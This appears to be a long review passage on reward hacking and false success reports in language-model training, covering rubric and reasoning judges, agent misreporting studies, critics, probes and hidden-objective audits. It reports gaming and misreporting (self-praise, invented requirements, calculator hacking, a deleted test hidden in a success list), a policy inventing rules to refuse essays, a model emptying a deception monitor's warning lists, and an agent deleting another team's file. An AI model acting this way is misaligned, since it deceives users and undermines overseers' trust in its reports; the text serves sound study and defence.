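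The same reward model did not cause this harm in a milder form of training. Liu and Wang had it pick the best and worst of eight responses from the starting policy, then trained a new policy once on those fixed pairs. Accuracy on MulDimIF rose to 54.4%. In GRPO, by contrast, the policy keeps producing new responses for the judge to score, so a small preference for self-praise can grow as training continues.

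The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking evidence, because ReVeR also differs from Rubric-ARM in how it writes criteria, in scoring responses one at a time, and in how it was trained. The failures are well measured, but Liu and Wang trained each policy only once and don't report how often Rubric-ARM approved responses that broke the rules. They call the pattern "consistent with reward hacking", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

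*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier report of models writing long self-evaluations that fooled rubric graders. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed to satisfy its rubric even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. To measure the effect, the researchers had a judge regrade the flagged responses. The judge had to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as satisfied, and was told not to give credit for claims alone. Without the second rule, it could have quoted a claim as the supporting text.

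### Simple judges, reasoning judges and a refusal

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026; a separate group from Liu and Wang) tested how well using a stronger judge solves the problems of a weak one. They had gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, score responses from 0 to 9 as the "gold-standard" judge. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores.

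Some of these smaller judges gave a score immediately. The others, called reasoning judges, first wrote out an assessment, which they had learned to do from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. The researchers used both kinds to train policies with GRPO and had the gold-standard judge score the policies during training.

Most policies trained by a simple judge eventually reached that judge's maximum score of 9. Their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then fell sharply. Larger simple judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Giving the largest one rubrics written by the gold-standard judge or penalising the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour didn't prevent it either.

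Policies trained with reasoning judges looked much better. They again received nearly the maximum score from their training judges, but the gold-standard judge also scored them very highly. The gold-standard scores rose slowly until between 700 and 1,000 training steps, then much faster.

The researchers read 100 responses from one of these policies, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently used the same strategy. When a user asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, saying that platform rules prohibited writing essays. It added a line marking the end of the response and then praised the refusal as correct. Finally, it invented a rule that prohibited exactly what the user had requested.

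In its written reasoning, the gold-standard judge treated the invented policy as real and called the refusal correct, and it gave the response a 9. Its instructions already told it to look for responses crafted to win a high score and to rate them very poorly. The researchers tried several further changes to the instructions, including some aimed at this exact pattern, but the judge still missed it.

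### Whether the high scores reflected better answers

The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training and was the judge for the second version of Arena-Hard. The researchers also trained a Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses instead of scoring them one at a time. These are the benchmark's scores, adjusted for style:

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
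|---|---|---|
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with the scoring judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |

A small model had apparently caught up with some of the strongest models of 2025. Without the style adjustment, the pairwise-trained policy scored 99.2% and 97.2%, higher than every other model listed.

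The responses are strong evidence against taking these scores at face value. The policy trained with the scoring judge had learned to refuse reasonable requests. The pairwise-trained policy added false end-of-text markers and repeatedly praised its own work. It also made up requirements that its response met but the competing response might not meet. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and marked the other response down for missing them.

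It is less certain how much of each score came from the tricks. The researchers did not have people grade the benchmark responses, and some of the pairwise-trained policy's answers may have been useful apart from the additions. The refusals are clearer failures, because a user who asked for an essay didn't get one. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not do as well on the benchmark, so the result also depends on the starting model.

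The strategy probably fooled the gold-standard judge partly because the reasoning judges had learned from that judge's reasoning and picked up its weaknesses. When the researchers trained reasoning judges without examples of that reasoning, the resulting policies again scored well only with their training judges. The static test gave little warning of these outcomes. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold-standard judge, the largest simple judge scored 87.8 and the smaller of the two main reasoning judges scored 85.9, yet the policies trained with them fared very differently under the gold-standard judge.

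### What a gold-standard judge can establish

Liu and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b as the "gold-standard" judge, meaning that they defined success as a high score from it. This let them measure how well a smaller judge could stand in for a larger one. The policy that refused to write essays succeeded by that definition, and someone would notice its failure only by comparing the response with the user's request.

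In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the researchers grade the policy's answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. They treat a growing gap between the scores as a sign of reward hacking, but they caution that the stronger judge "is not ground truth".

The model of a score as true quality plus bias shows what that gap can measure. If both judges grade the same answer on the same scale, true quality cancels when one score is subtracted from the other:

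training judge's score − stronger judge's score = *B*<sub>training</sub> − *B*<sub>stronger</sub> + noise.

The gap therefore measures the difference between the judges' biases. It can't reveal a bias they share, as these invented scores show:

| Response | True quality | Training judge | Stronger judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Trick that fools only the training judge | 1 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
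| Trick that fools both judges | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

The policies trained with simple judges resemble the second row, and the refusing policy resembles the third. A growing gap is good evidence that a policy is exploiting something specific to its training judge. *Rubric Dropout* correctly notes that a constant bias in either judge can't create this growth. But if both judges share a weakness that doesn't affect ordinary answers, the gap will stay small even when the policy learns to exploit that weakness and the effect becomes large.

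Adding another judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, even though it was a different model with different instructions and prompts. But both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 come from OpenAI, so this doesn't show that the same responses would fool a judge from another developer.

In the experiment's most informative check, Liu and colleagues found the pattern in all 100 responses they examined. If they chose these responses at random, the policy almost certainly used the pattern at least 97% of the time. At a rate of 97%, all 100 responses would show it only about 5% of the time (0.97<sup>100</sup>).

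## Agents that report work they have not done

A software agent may make dozens of tool calls during a job, such as searches, file edits and test runs, but its user often reads only the final message. That user is judging the agent entirely by the agent's own account of its work. The booking assistants that hid a tool error were a small laboratory example of this problem.

False reports are easier to study than most failures of this kind because the software usually logs each tool call and its result, and developers can often read the model's written reasoning too. A reviewer can then compare what the agent reported with what it did. OpenAI and the research organisation Transluce have both done this with large numbers of real conversations.

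### A browser used as a calculator

OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. In a hypothetical example, a user might ask what 40 kg of copper is worth today. The model could enter a remembered price times 40 into the browser tool and present the result as something it had looked up. The multiplication would be right, but the price might be a year old, and the user would trust it more because the model seemed to have checked.

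Williams and Carroll, who led the booking experiment, later studied this behaviour with a team at OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call it "calculator hacking". They know of no other significant new kind of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT conversations across the GPT-5 releases they examined.

The paper does not identify what in training caused the habit, and its evidence alone does not settle whether feedback did. Rewarding the model for using the browser, without checking what it used the browser for, would be enough to produce the habit, because doing a sum in the browser counts as use and takes less work than a search.

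OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, the safety report published with the model, still lists this behaviour as deceptive, under the label "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The label suggests a motive, avoiding citations, that the later paper's description leaves out.

### Replaying real conversations

To forecast how an unreleased model will behave, Williams and colleagues remove identifying details from real conversations with the current model, cut each one off just after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches many of these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet listed. For kinds already listed, a grader model labels each reply, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the share flagged with the forecast.

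They found that this audit would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released, but they ran it only after the release.

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests.

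The GPT-5.4 audit would probably find any new behaviour present in at least 0.00286% of replies, if its assumptions hold. The team examined about 700,000 real conversations and assumed that the audit would detect anything that occurred at least ten times. A behaviour present in 0.00286% of replies would occur 20 times on average, and the chance of its occurring fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. With up to ten unknown behaviours at least that common, the chance that any of them occurs fewer than ten times is therefore at most 5%. The audit found no new kind of behaviour. But nobody knows how reliably it detects behaviours that are in the data, and the team could test this only on calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

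The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were good for some kinds of false report and poor for others. The researchers fixed them after the model's release but before looking at the results. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have finished a task or answered a question without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
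| Misstates what a tool returned, or invents a result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

About one in 390 GPT-5.4 replies contained a false claim of finished work. False statements about tools became three times as common as in GPT-5.2, and the replays predicted this closely. The replays also predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, but it tripled. It still made up only about 3% of the flags in the eight categories of misaligned action, which also include invented facts and concealed uncertainty. A reply can receive more than one flag, so this is not exactly the share of replies that were misleading.

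The team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations to find out why the calculator forecast was 21 times too low. The model and the source of the conversations stayed the same, so any remaining difference between the replayed rate and the real one had to come from the replay software. That software caused most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that it generated replies differently from ChatGPT, and have since fixed this.

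The problem is harder with coding agents, which may make hundreds of tool calls that depend on files and online services. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so a second language model has to imitate the tools. In a trial on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones at first mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, almost chance, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only network services.

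These counts leave out business customers, coding products and conversations with file attachments, so a false statement about an uploaded document would not be counted. The graders also depend on the model's written reasoning to detect many kinds of deception. If later models' written reasoning reveals less, the measured rate could fall even if the models deceive just as often.

### Questions about images that were not there

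False reports were a known problem before GPT-5.1. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, sometimes made false claims about actions it had taken, said it had completed tasks it hadn't, or invented past experiences. OpenAI measured this by giving models tasks they could not properly do. In one test, it asked questions about scientific charts from the CharXiv dataset but removed every image.

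OpenAI had removed the charts, so it knew that any description of one was false. Someone who reads only the answer, such as a user who wrongly thinks a chart has uploaded, can't tell whether the model read a value from the chart or made it up.

| Test | Deceptive responses, o3 | Deceptive responses, GPT-5's reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about charts, with the images removed | 87% | 9% |
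| Browsing tasks with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle the agent could not overcome | 47% | 17% |

OpenAI suggests two sources for such behaviour. A model may pick it up from deceptive text while learning to predict human writing. Reinforcement learning may also train it to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, because attempts that succeed at this earn a high reward. In the system card, OpenAI presents these as general possibilities and does not attribute o3's 87% to either.

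A missing chart illustrates the second explanation. If training gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and nothing otherwise, a model that guesses right 20% of the time receives 0.2 on average, while one that admits the chart is missing receives nothing. A grader that checks only the answer also gives the model no reason to describe its steps truthfully. The Interconnects article *OpenAI's o3* links the model's odd behaviour to OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning to train o3 to use tools, whereas earlier reasoning models were trained, roughly speaking, to get mathematics and code right. This fits the timing, but it is a hypothesis.

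Halstead and Westover suspect another part of the training, "deliberative alignment", in which OpenAI teaches models to reason about its written rules before they answer. They gave o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, a program and insisted that it work out the result by following the algorithm exactly as written. They report that on some difficult requests like this, a reasoning model's written reasoning often reveals intentional deception. They explain how deliberative alignment might lead to this, but they also list other explanations and propose experiments that could distinguish between them.

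Imitation seems to explain some false claims better than reward does. A model that has learned from people's writing can say that a document took all afternoon to read when it took a few seconds. A person who wrote the same sentence may have been telling the truth. Most users would prefer the faster reading, so it's hard to see how their approval would have taught the model to say this. Imitation and reward may well operate together.

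### Paying for an admission of failure

To correct this, OpenAI built training tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for reporting that it could not do them. Some coding tasks lacked network access or hardware the agent needed, some tools returned errors, and some requests were missing an essential part, such as an image. The office-work model described earlier had been given impossible tasks only by accident.

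The reward for admitting failure has to be higher than the average reward for a false claim of success, but lower than the reward for success. Suppose a grader accepts 60% of false claims and gives a reward of 1 for each claim it accepts, so that a false claim earns 0.6 on average. If an honest admission earns 0.7, it beats a false claim, and an agent with an even chance of success still does better by trying first, because it can expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, compared with 0.7 for giving up immediately. If an admission earned 1, the agent would have no reason to try. OpenAI could avoid rewarding agents for giving up on solvable tasks because it had made the tasks impossible itself and knew which admissions were true.

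The drop from 87% to 9% is large, but the model had trained on tasks much like the ones in the table. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a public collection of unanswerable or badly posed questions, where GPT-5's reasoning model declined to answer 53% of the questions it should have declined, up from 44% for o3. In the coding tests, it was less deceptive than o3 for ten of the eleven kinds of obstacle. OpenAI published no results for a version of the model without the honesty training, so other differences between the two models may explain some of the change.

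The rates in these tests are much higher than in real chats because every test task contained an obstacle. If 1.5% of ordinary replies met an obstacle and the model misreported 17% of those, the overall rate would be 0.26%. This matches the rate of false completion claims later measured in GPT-5.4, but the 1.5% is a guess.

### A deleted test in a list of converted ones

OpenAI's main count did not include coding agents, whose false reports can do lasting damage because people build on the code. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), Zhang and a team at Transluce studied about 8,600 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from Transluce's own work.

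In one session, an agent was updating a project's tests after removing a feature. One test kept failing, and the agent deleted it. In its reasoning, the agent noted the deletion and added that most of the core functionality was intact. It opened its message to the user with "Perfect!" and put a green tick beside "Integration Tests Converted". Under that heading, it listed 16 converted tests in the file that had contained the deleted test.

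Deleting a test can be reasonable when the feature it covers no longer exists. The user might have agreed to it here, but the report gave them no reason to ask. Anyone who read a list of the changed lines would have seen the deletion, but a successful test run would not have revealed it, because a deleted test can't fail.

Zhang calls this *overselling*, which means the agent suggests that its work is more complete or better verified than the session's record supports. Examples include declaring unfinished tasks done, overstating certainty and concealing continuing errors. A case is severe only if it is also flagrant or consequential. Flagrant cases are either blatant and persistent or show evidence of malicious intent, and consequential ones include destructive actions that are hard to reverse. Transluce counted weakening oversight or review as a separate behaviour.

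| Source of sessions | Sessions judged for overselling | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,788 | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own work | 3,627 | 0.1% |

The rate of around 2% in Transluce's summary is for the public sessions alone. Both sources together give about 1%. The 1.8% rate for public sessions has a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, which accounts for chance but not for how the sessions were chosen. The large difference between the sources could come from the models, the tasks or the way people supervised their agents. Zhang warns against using the data to rank models, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

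A language model labelled the sessions using a written rubric. To write the rubric, the team gave Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, an informal description of the behaviour, annotated sessions and examples of good rubrics for other behaviours. Claude expanded these into a definition, a decision procedure and worked examples taken from separate sessions that people had spot-checked. The researchers reviewed the result and rewrote parts by hand. For each session, the labelling model decided whether overselling had occurred, whether that was hard to judge, and whether the case was severe.

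The team took particular care to avoid false alarms among severe cases, which was necessary because the behaviour is so rare. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1% of innocent sessions, more than half of an observed 1.8% would be mistakes. The judge flagged only about 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions, so its false-alarm rate there can't have been much higher than that. If its false-alarm rate was similarly low for the public sessions, most of its flags there were right, though longer or messier sessions might produce more false alarms.

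Like most observations of deployed products, these data can't show what role training played. An agent might overstate its work because a grader rewarded passing tests, because human raters liked confident summaries, or because its training data contained many cheerful progress reports. The published rates also don't show how many users believed the reports, so they are not false approval rates.

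### What a cheating score counts

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. Of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, Reward Hacking is the closest to this subject. It scores the newest models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
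| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, a news article about the launch, lists three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. Tampering with the scorer can make a failed task look successful, but the other two need not create a false appearance. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The agent did free the space, so an evaluator who checked only that would have been right to approve the result. But the agent had broken a different rule, and without a report, the other team was left to discover the loss.

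A model's score therefore doesn't measure its rate of false reports and can't be compared with Transluce's 1.8% or OpenAI's 0.26%. The tracker's other benchmarks include misuse of chemistry and biology, resistance to hidden instructions, sycophancy and manipulative tactics. Some of these concern misleading a user, but they are less directly about whether an agent did the work it reported.

By its own measure, the test shows very large differences between models. Faisal gives scores of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small gaps mean less because the score averages 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheats in one and never in the others gets 4%. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models is smaller than that, and the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays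 for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

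## Methods for finding failures that evaluators miss

A tool log can reveal that an agent claimed a search it never ran, but it can't show that a program mishandles an unusual input or that a model has learned to exploit its reward model. Researchers have tried to find such failures by having a second model criticise the answer, by reading the first model's internal activity, and by giving teams of auditors access to its training data. Researchers need to know which faults exist to measure how many a method misses, so most of these tests used faults planted deliberately.

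### Critics that point to errors

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT receives a question and an answer and writes comments, each quoting the part of the answer it concerns.

A critique directs the evaluator's attention to an error already in the answer, but it doesn't add new evidence. In one example, a program should open files only inside a folder called `/safedir`, so it checks whether a file's path begins with those characters. Someone who tests it with one file inside the folder and one elsewhere would probably approve it. CriticGPT wrote a comment pointing out that a similarly named folder could get past the check, as `/safedir_old` would. But a critic given only the camera image of the 2017 gripper would have had the same trouble judging depth as the human evaluators.

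Contractors created training data for CriticGPT by inserting subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and explaining each bug. They were asked to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model and then CriticGPT.

CriticGPT is itself trained on human approval, so it could learn to write critiques that only sound convincing. The inserted bugs reduce this risk because the contractors know of at least one real error and can check whether a critique found it.

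CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on a typical program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the reviewers' shorter critiques, and also to gaps in the reviewers' knowledge of particular software and the difficulty of some bugs.

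### Errors in answers already rated "flawless"

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these tasks did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer using the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

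These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it flagged 300 of 1,000 "flawless" answers, people would confirm serious problems in 72. Contractors who reread all 1,000 without help would give low ratings to about 60. In this example, the critic saves a lot of reading but finds only slightly more problems.

The confirmations are also human judgements, not independent measurements of the true outcome, so a persuasive critique could lead a reviewer to mark down a good answer. The result is still evidence that answers first rated "flawless" can have serious problems, and that a critic can help people decide which answers to reread.

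### The critics' own mistakes

CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than people did. McAleese and colleagues could partly control this by generating 28 candidate critiques for each answer and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

A larger bonus favours critiques with more comments. These catch more real errors but also contain more false or trivial complaints. The researchers don't know which balance would be best for collecting training data.

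Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted comments and less often added their own. Their critiques covered more of the serious problems than those of unaided contractors and contained fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own. They were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's, so the contractors mainly helped by removing bad comments.

The evidence is less informative about errors that a policy has learned to make convincing. People inserted the bugs in one test set, and the other contained natural errors that a human rater had already caught. Wen and colleagues note that most research on assisting evaluators does not test the assistance on subtle, misleading errors. The programs were also short, and reviewers did not have to search through a project with many files.

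McAleese and colleagues did not train a new policy on critic-assisted judgements to see whether it improved. They assumed that catching more bugs would produce better training data and a better policy, but acknowledged that critics could introduce consistent biases. A policy could then learn to exploit those biases, as it can with any judge model.

### How a probe works

A *probe* uses information that the answer doesn't contain, whereas a critic reads the same answer as the evaluator. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. A probe is a small program that uses these numbers to estimate something about the model's state, such as whether it is writing flawed code.

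Wen and colleagues describe a simple probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built in 2024 from just two example texts. In both, someone asks the assistant if it is a helpful AI. It answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gives a list of numbers, *v*. The probe then scores a new text with activations *a* by calculating

*v* · *a* = *v*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *v*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + …

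For example, if *v* is (2, −1), activations of (3, 1) score 5 and activations of (1, 3) score −1. The first set lies further in the direction of the "no" answer, so it counts as more suspicious. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this probe on a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared in its prompt. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, so it almost always scored a flawed program above a sound one.

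Wen and colleagues then tried a similar probe on their own RLHF-trained programmer, whose wrong programs had become more convincing to human evaluators. They replaced the simple calculation with a small neural network and tried different layers and training settings. The new probe still worked well on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained programmer. They reported the best result across these settings, which usually makes a method look better than it is, so the failure is fairly convincing.

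### Why the probe may have failed

The sleeper agent's trigger switches it between two kinds of behaviour, and the probe may detect that switch instead of the flaw in the program. The RLHF-trained coding model has no such trigger. It may also have no internal sign that a program is wrong, because a policy can learn to write programs that handle simple inputs without representing the unusual inputs on which they fail.

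Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found faults in the training setup that make the comparison harder to interpret. The code had cut off the problem description in roughly a third of the programming tasks. If the missing part contained a requirement, the policy could break it without having the information needed to recognize the mistake, and a probe could not recover that information from the model.

But the missing text probably doesn't explain the whole failure. Suppose it affected a third of the correct programs and a third of the incorrect ones. Suppose also that the probe classified programs at random when text was missing and perfectly otherwise. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect program, both descriptions would be complete 4/9 of the time, one would be complete 4/9 of the time, and neither would be complete 1/9 of the time. The AUROC would be

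4/9 × 1 + 4/9 × 0.75 + 1/9 × 0.5 = 0.83,

which is far above chance. A probe that worked nearly perfectly on complete problems should therefore have shown some success overall, unless the missing text also changed what the policy learned during training.

Wen and colleagues conclude that detecting deliberately trained flaws may be a poor test of whether a method will detect unintended ones. That warning seems right, but the two models differed in more than their developers' intentions, including the trigger and the kinds of mistakes they made. Repeating the test on a policy trained with complete problem descriptions would be a better comparison.

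### An audit of a model with a planted fault

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could find a fault without knowing what it was. One group at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden fault, and four other teams investigated it.

The first group trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make. For example, the documents stated that reward models score recipes higher for including chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and score responses lower for advising people to see a doctor. The group then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors, using a simulated reward model that actually made them, and not to reveal what it was doing.

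The finished model also exploited the other five errors, although this later training had never rewarded that. It had learned a more general tendency to do whatever its training text described as scoring well with reward models. When the researchers left out the invented documents, the model showed this tendency much less.

This goes further than most documented cases of false success, where a policy may have learned only the behaviour that earned approval. But the researchers planted this fault on purpose to test whether auditors could find it, so the exercise doesn't show that ordinary training would produce it.

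The auditors had to explain why the model ended poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. A correct report had to attribute this habit to the supposed reward-model errors and identify more than 90% of those errors. Three teams found the cause without needing the poetry clue.

| Team | Access | Total hours of work | Found the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
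| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | More than 70 | No |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can calculate its activations. A *sparse autoencoder* breaks those activations into many features, each tending to be active on certain kinds of text. Researchers can examine those texts to guess what a feature represents.

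One researcher on Team 1 succeeded after working for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at the features it activated. One of these features led to the invented documents about reward models. Team 2 first catalogued the model's strange behaviors in conversation, then used features to find what connected them.

Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's reply as a private note about what not to mention, and had the model continue it hundreds of times. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study that the invented documents described. The team was about to search the training data for those terms when it found the documents by searching for a fictional person's name that happened to recur.

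Team 4 noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at an average of 8.5 out of 10, but never found the cause. The team identified fewer than 15% of the model's related behaviours. Without the training data, it couldn't rule out that the developers had trained each odd habit separately.

### How much the auditors' access mattered

Access to training data probably made the largest difference. Team 3 had the model's weights but only talked to the model and searched the data, and it succeeded in a fraction of the time that Team 4 spent. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search for documents with similar meanings could have replaced Team 1's use of the autoencoder. In other cases, the autoencoder worked better. With only four teams of different sizes and backgrounds, the exercise can't reliably rank the methods.

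The data also made this audit easier than many real ones would be. About 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the main collection were invented documents that stated the supposed reward-model errors outright. A developer who has accidentally rewarded a misleading behaviour may have no document that describes it. The hovering gripper, for example, came from people's choices between video clips. On the other hand, the audited model was specially trained to hide its fault, and an ordinary model might not be.

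Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) recreated the audited model with Llama 3.3 70B and released it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They used the same invented documents but replaced reinforcement learning with simpler training on pairs of better and worse replies. The new model also exploited errors that this later training had not rewarded. After further training to resist questioning, it almost never revealed its fault to an automated interrogator.

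Two other questioning techniques also failed. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In the other, it continues a third-person description of an assistant with strange habits. Marks and colleagues had found that the first revealed information about reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each technique 100 times and got almost no such information.

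For the first technique, finding no revelations in 100 samples is only weak evidence of a change, because it would happen about 30% of the time even if the true rate were still 1.2% (0.988<sup>100</sup>). The second technique should have produced about 11 revelations in 100 samples at its earlier rate, so the new model does seem harder to question this way.

The model's internal activity was more promising. One autoencoder feature became active both when the model exploited several different reward-model errors and when it read the invented documents. The autoencoder had not been trained on those documents, so auditors might be able to use such a tool without first adapting it to the suspected fault. But the same feature was active on text about chemistry and technology, and an auditor could easily have ignored it. Sheshadri and colleagues did not repeat the exercise with teams, so they don't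 know whether the feature would have helped anyone find the fault.

### An automated auditor that needed a person

Exercises with human teams are hard to repeat because auditors who know the answer can't take the same test again. The post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* makes this point and adds that it is hard to recruit enough skilled auditors. An automated auditor can examine many more conversations, but somebody still has to check whether it identifies what matters in them.

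Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a combination of automated and human auditing in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two models that had no such training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

In one conversation, a model had to repair a service that kept crashing. The service searched other models' outputs for signs of deception and other dangerous behaviour. The model emptied the service's lists of warning signs and reported that the service was fixed. Someone who checked only whether the service was running might well have approved the repair. However, the model had learned to sabotage by imitating examples, so this is not a case of evaluators' approval teaching a model to fake success.

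The researcher classified all five models correctly, but the automated auditor's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The auditor had almost always recognised the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. That evidence was obscured when it combined thousands of conversations, because even the two harmless models often misbehaved in other ways.

An average can hide a few serious failures. In an invented example, 20 of 2,000 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest score 3, so the average is 3.07. Someone who looks only at the average will probably miss the sabotage, but reading the highest-scoring conversations will reveal it quickly. Robometer's overall accuracy similarly hid its trouble with neighbouring drawers.

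Treutlein and colleagues think the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if they had compared the saboteurs with the normal version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved less than their harmless test models. They also stress that the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they were doing. One stated in its written reasoning that its goal was to sabotage Anthropic. Such reasoning can become less informative if training rewards or penalises what it contains. In a small training run that Google analysed to estimate this effect, the share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.
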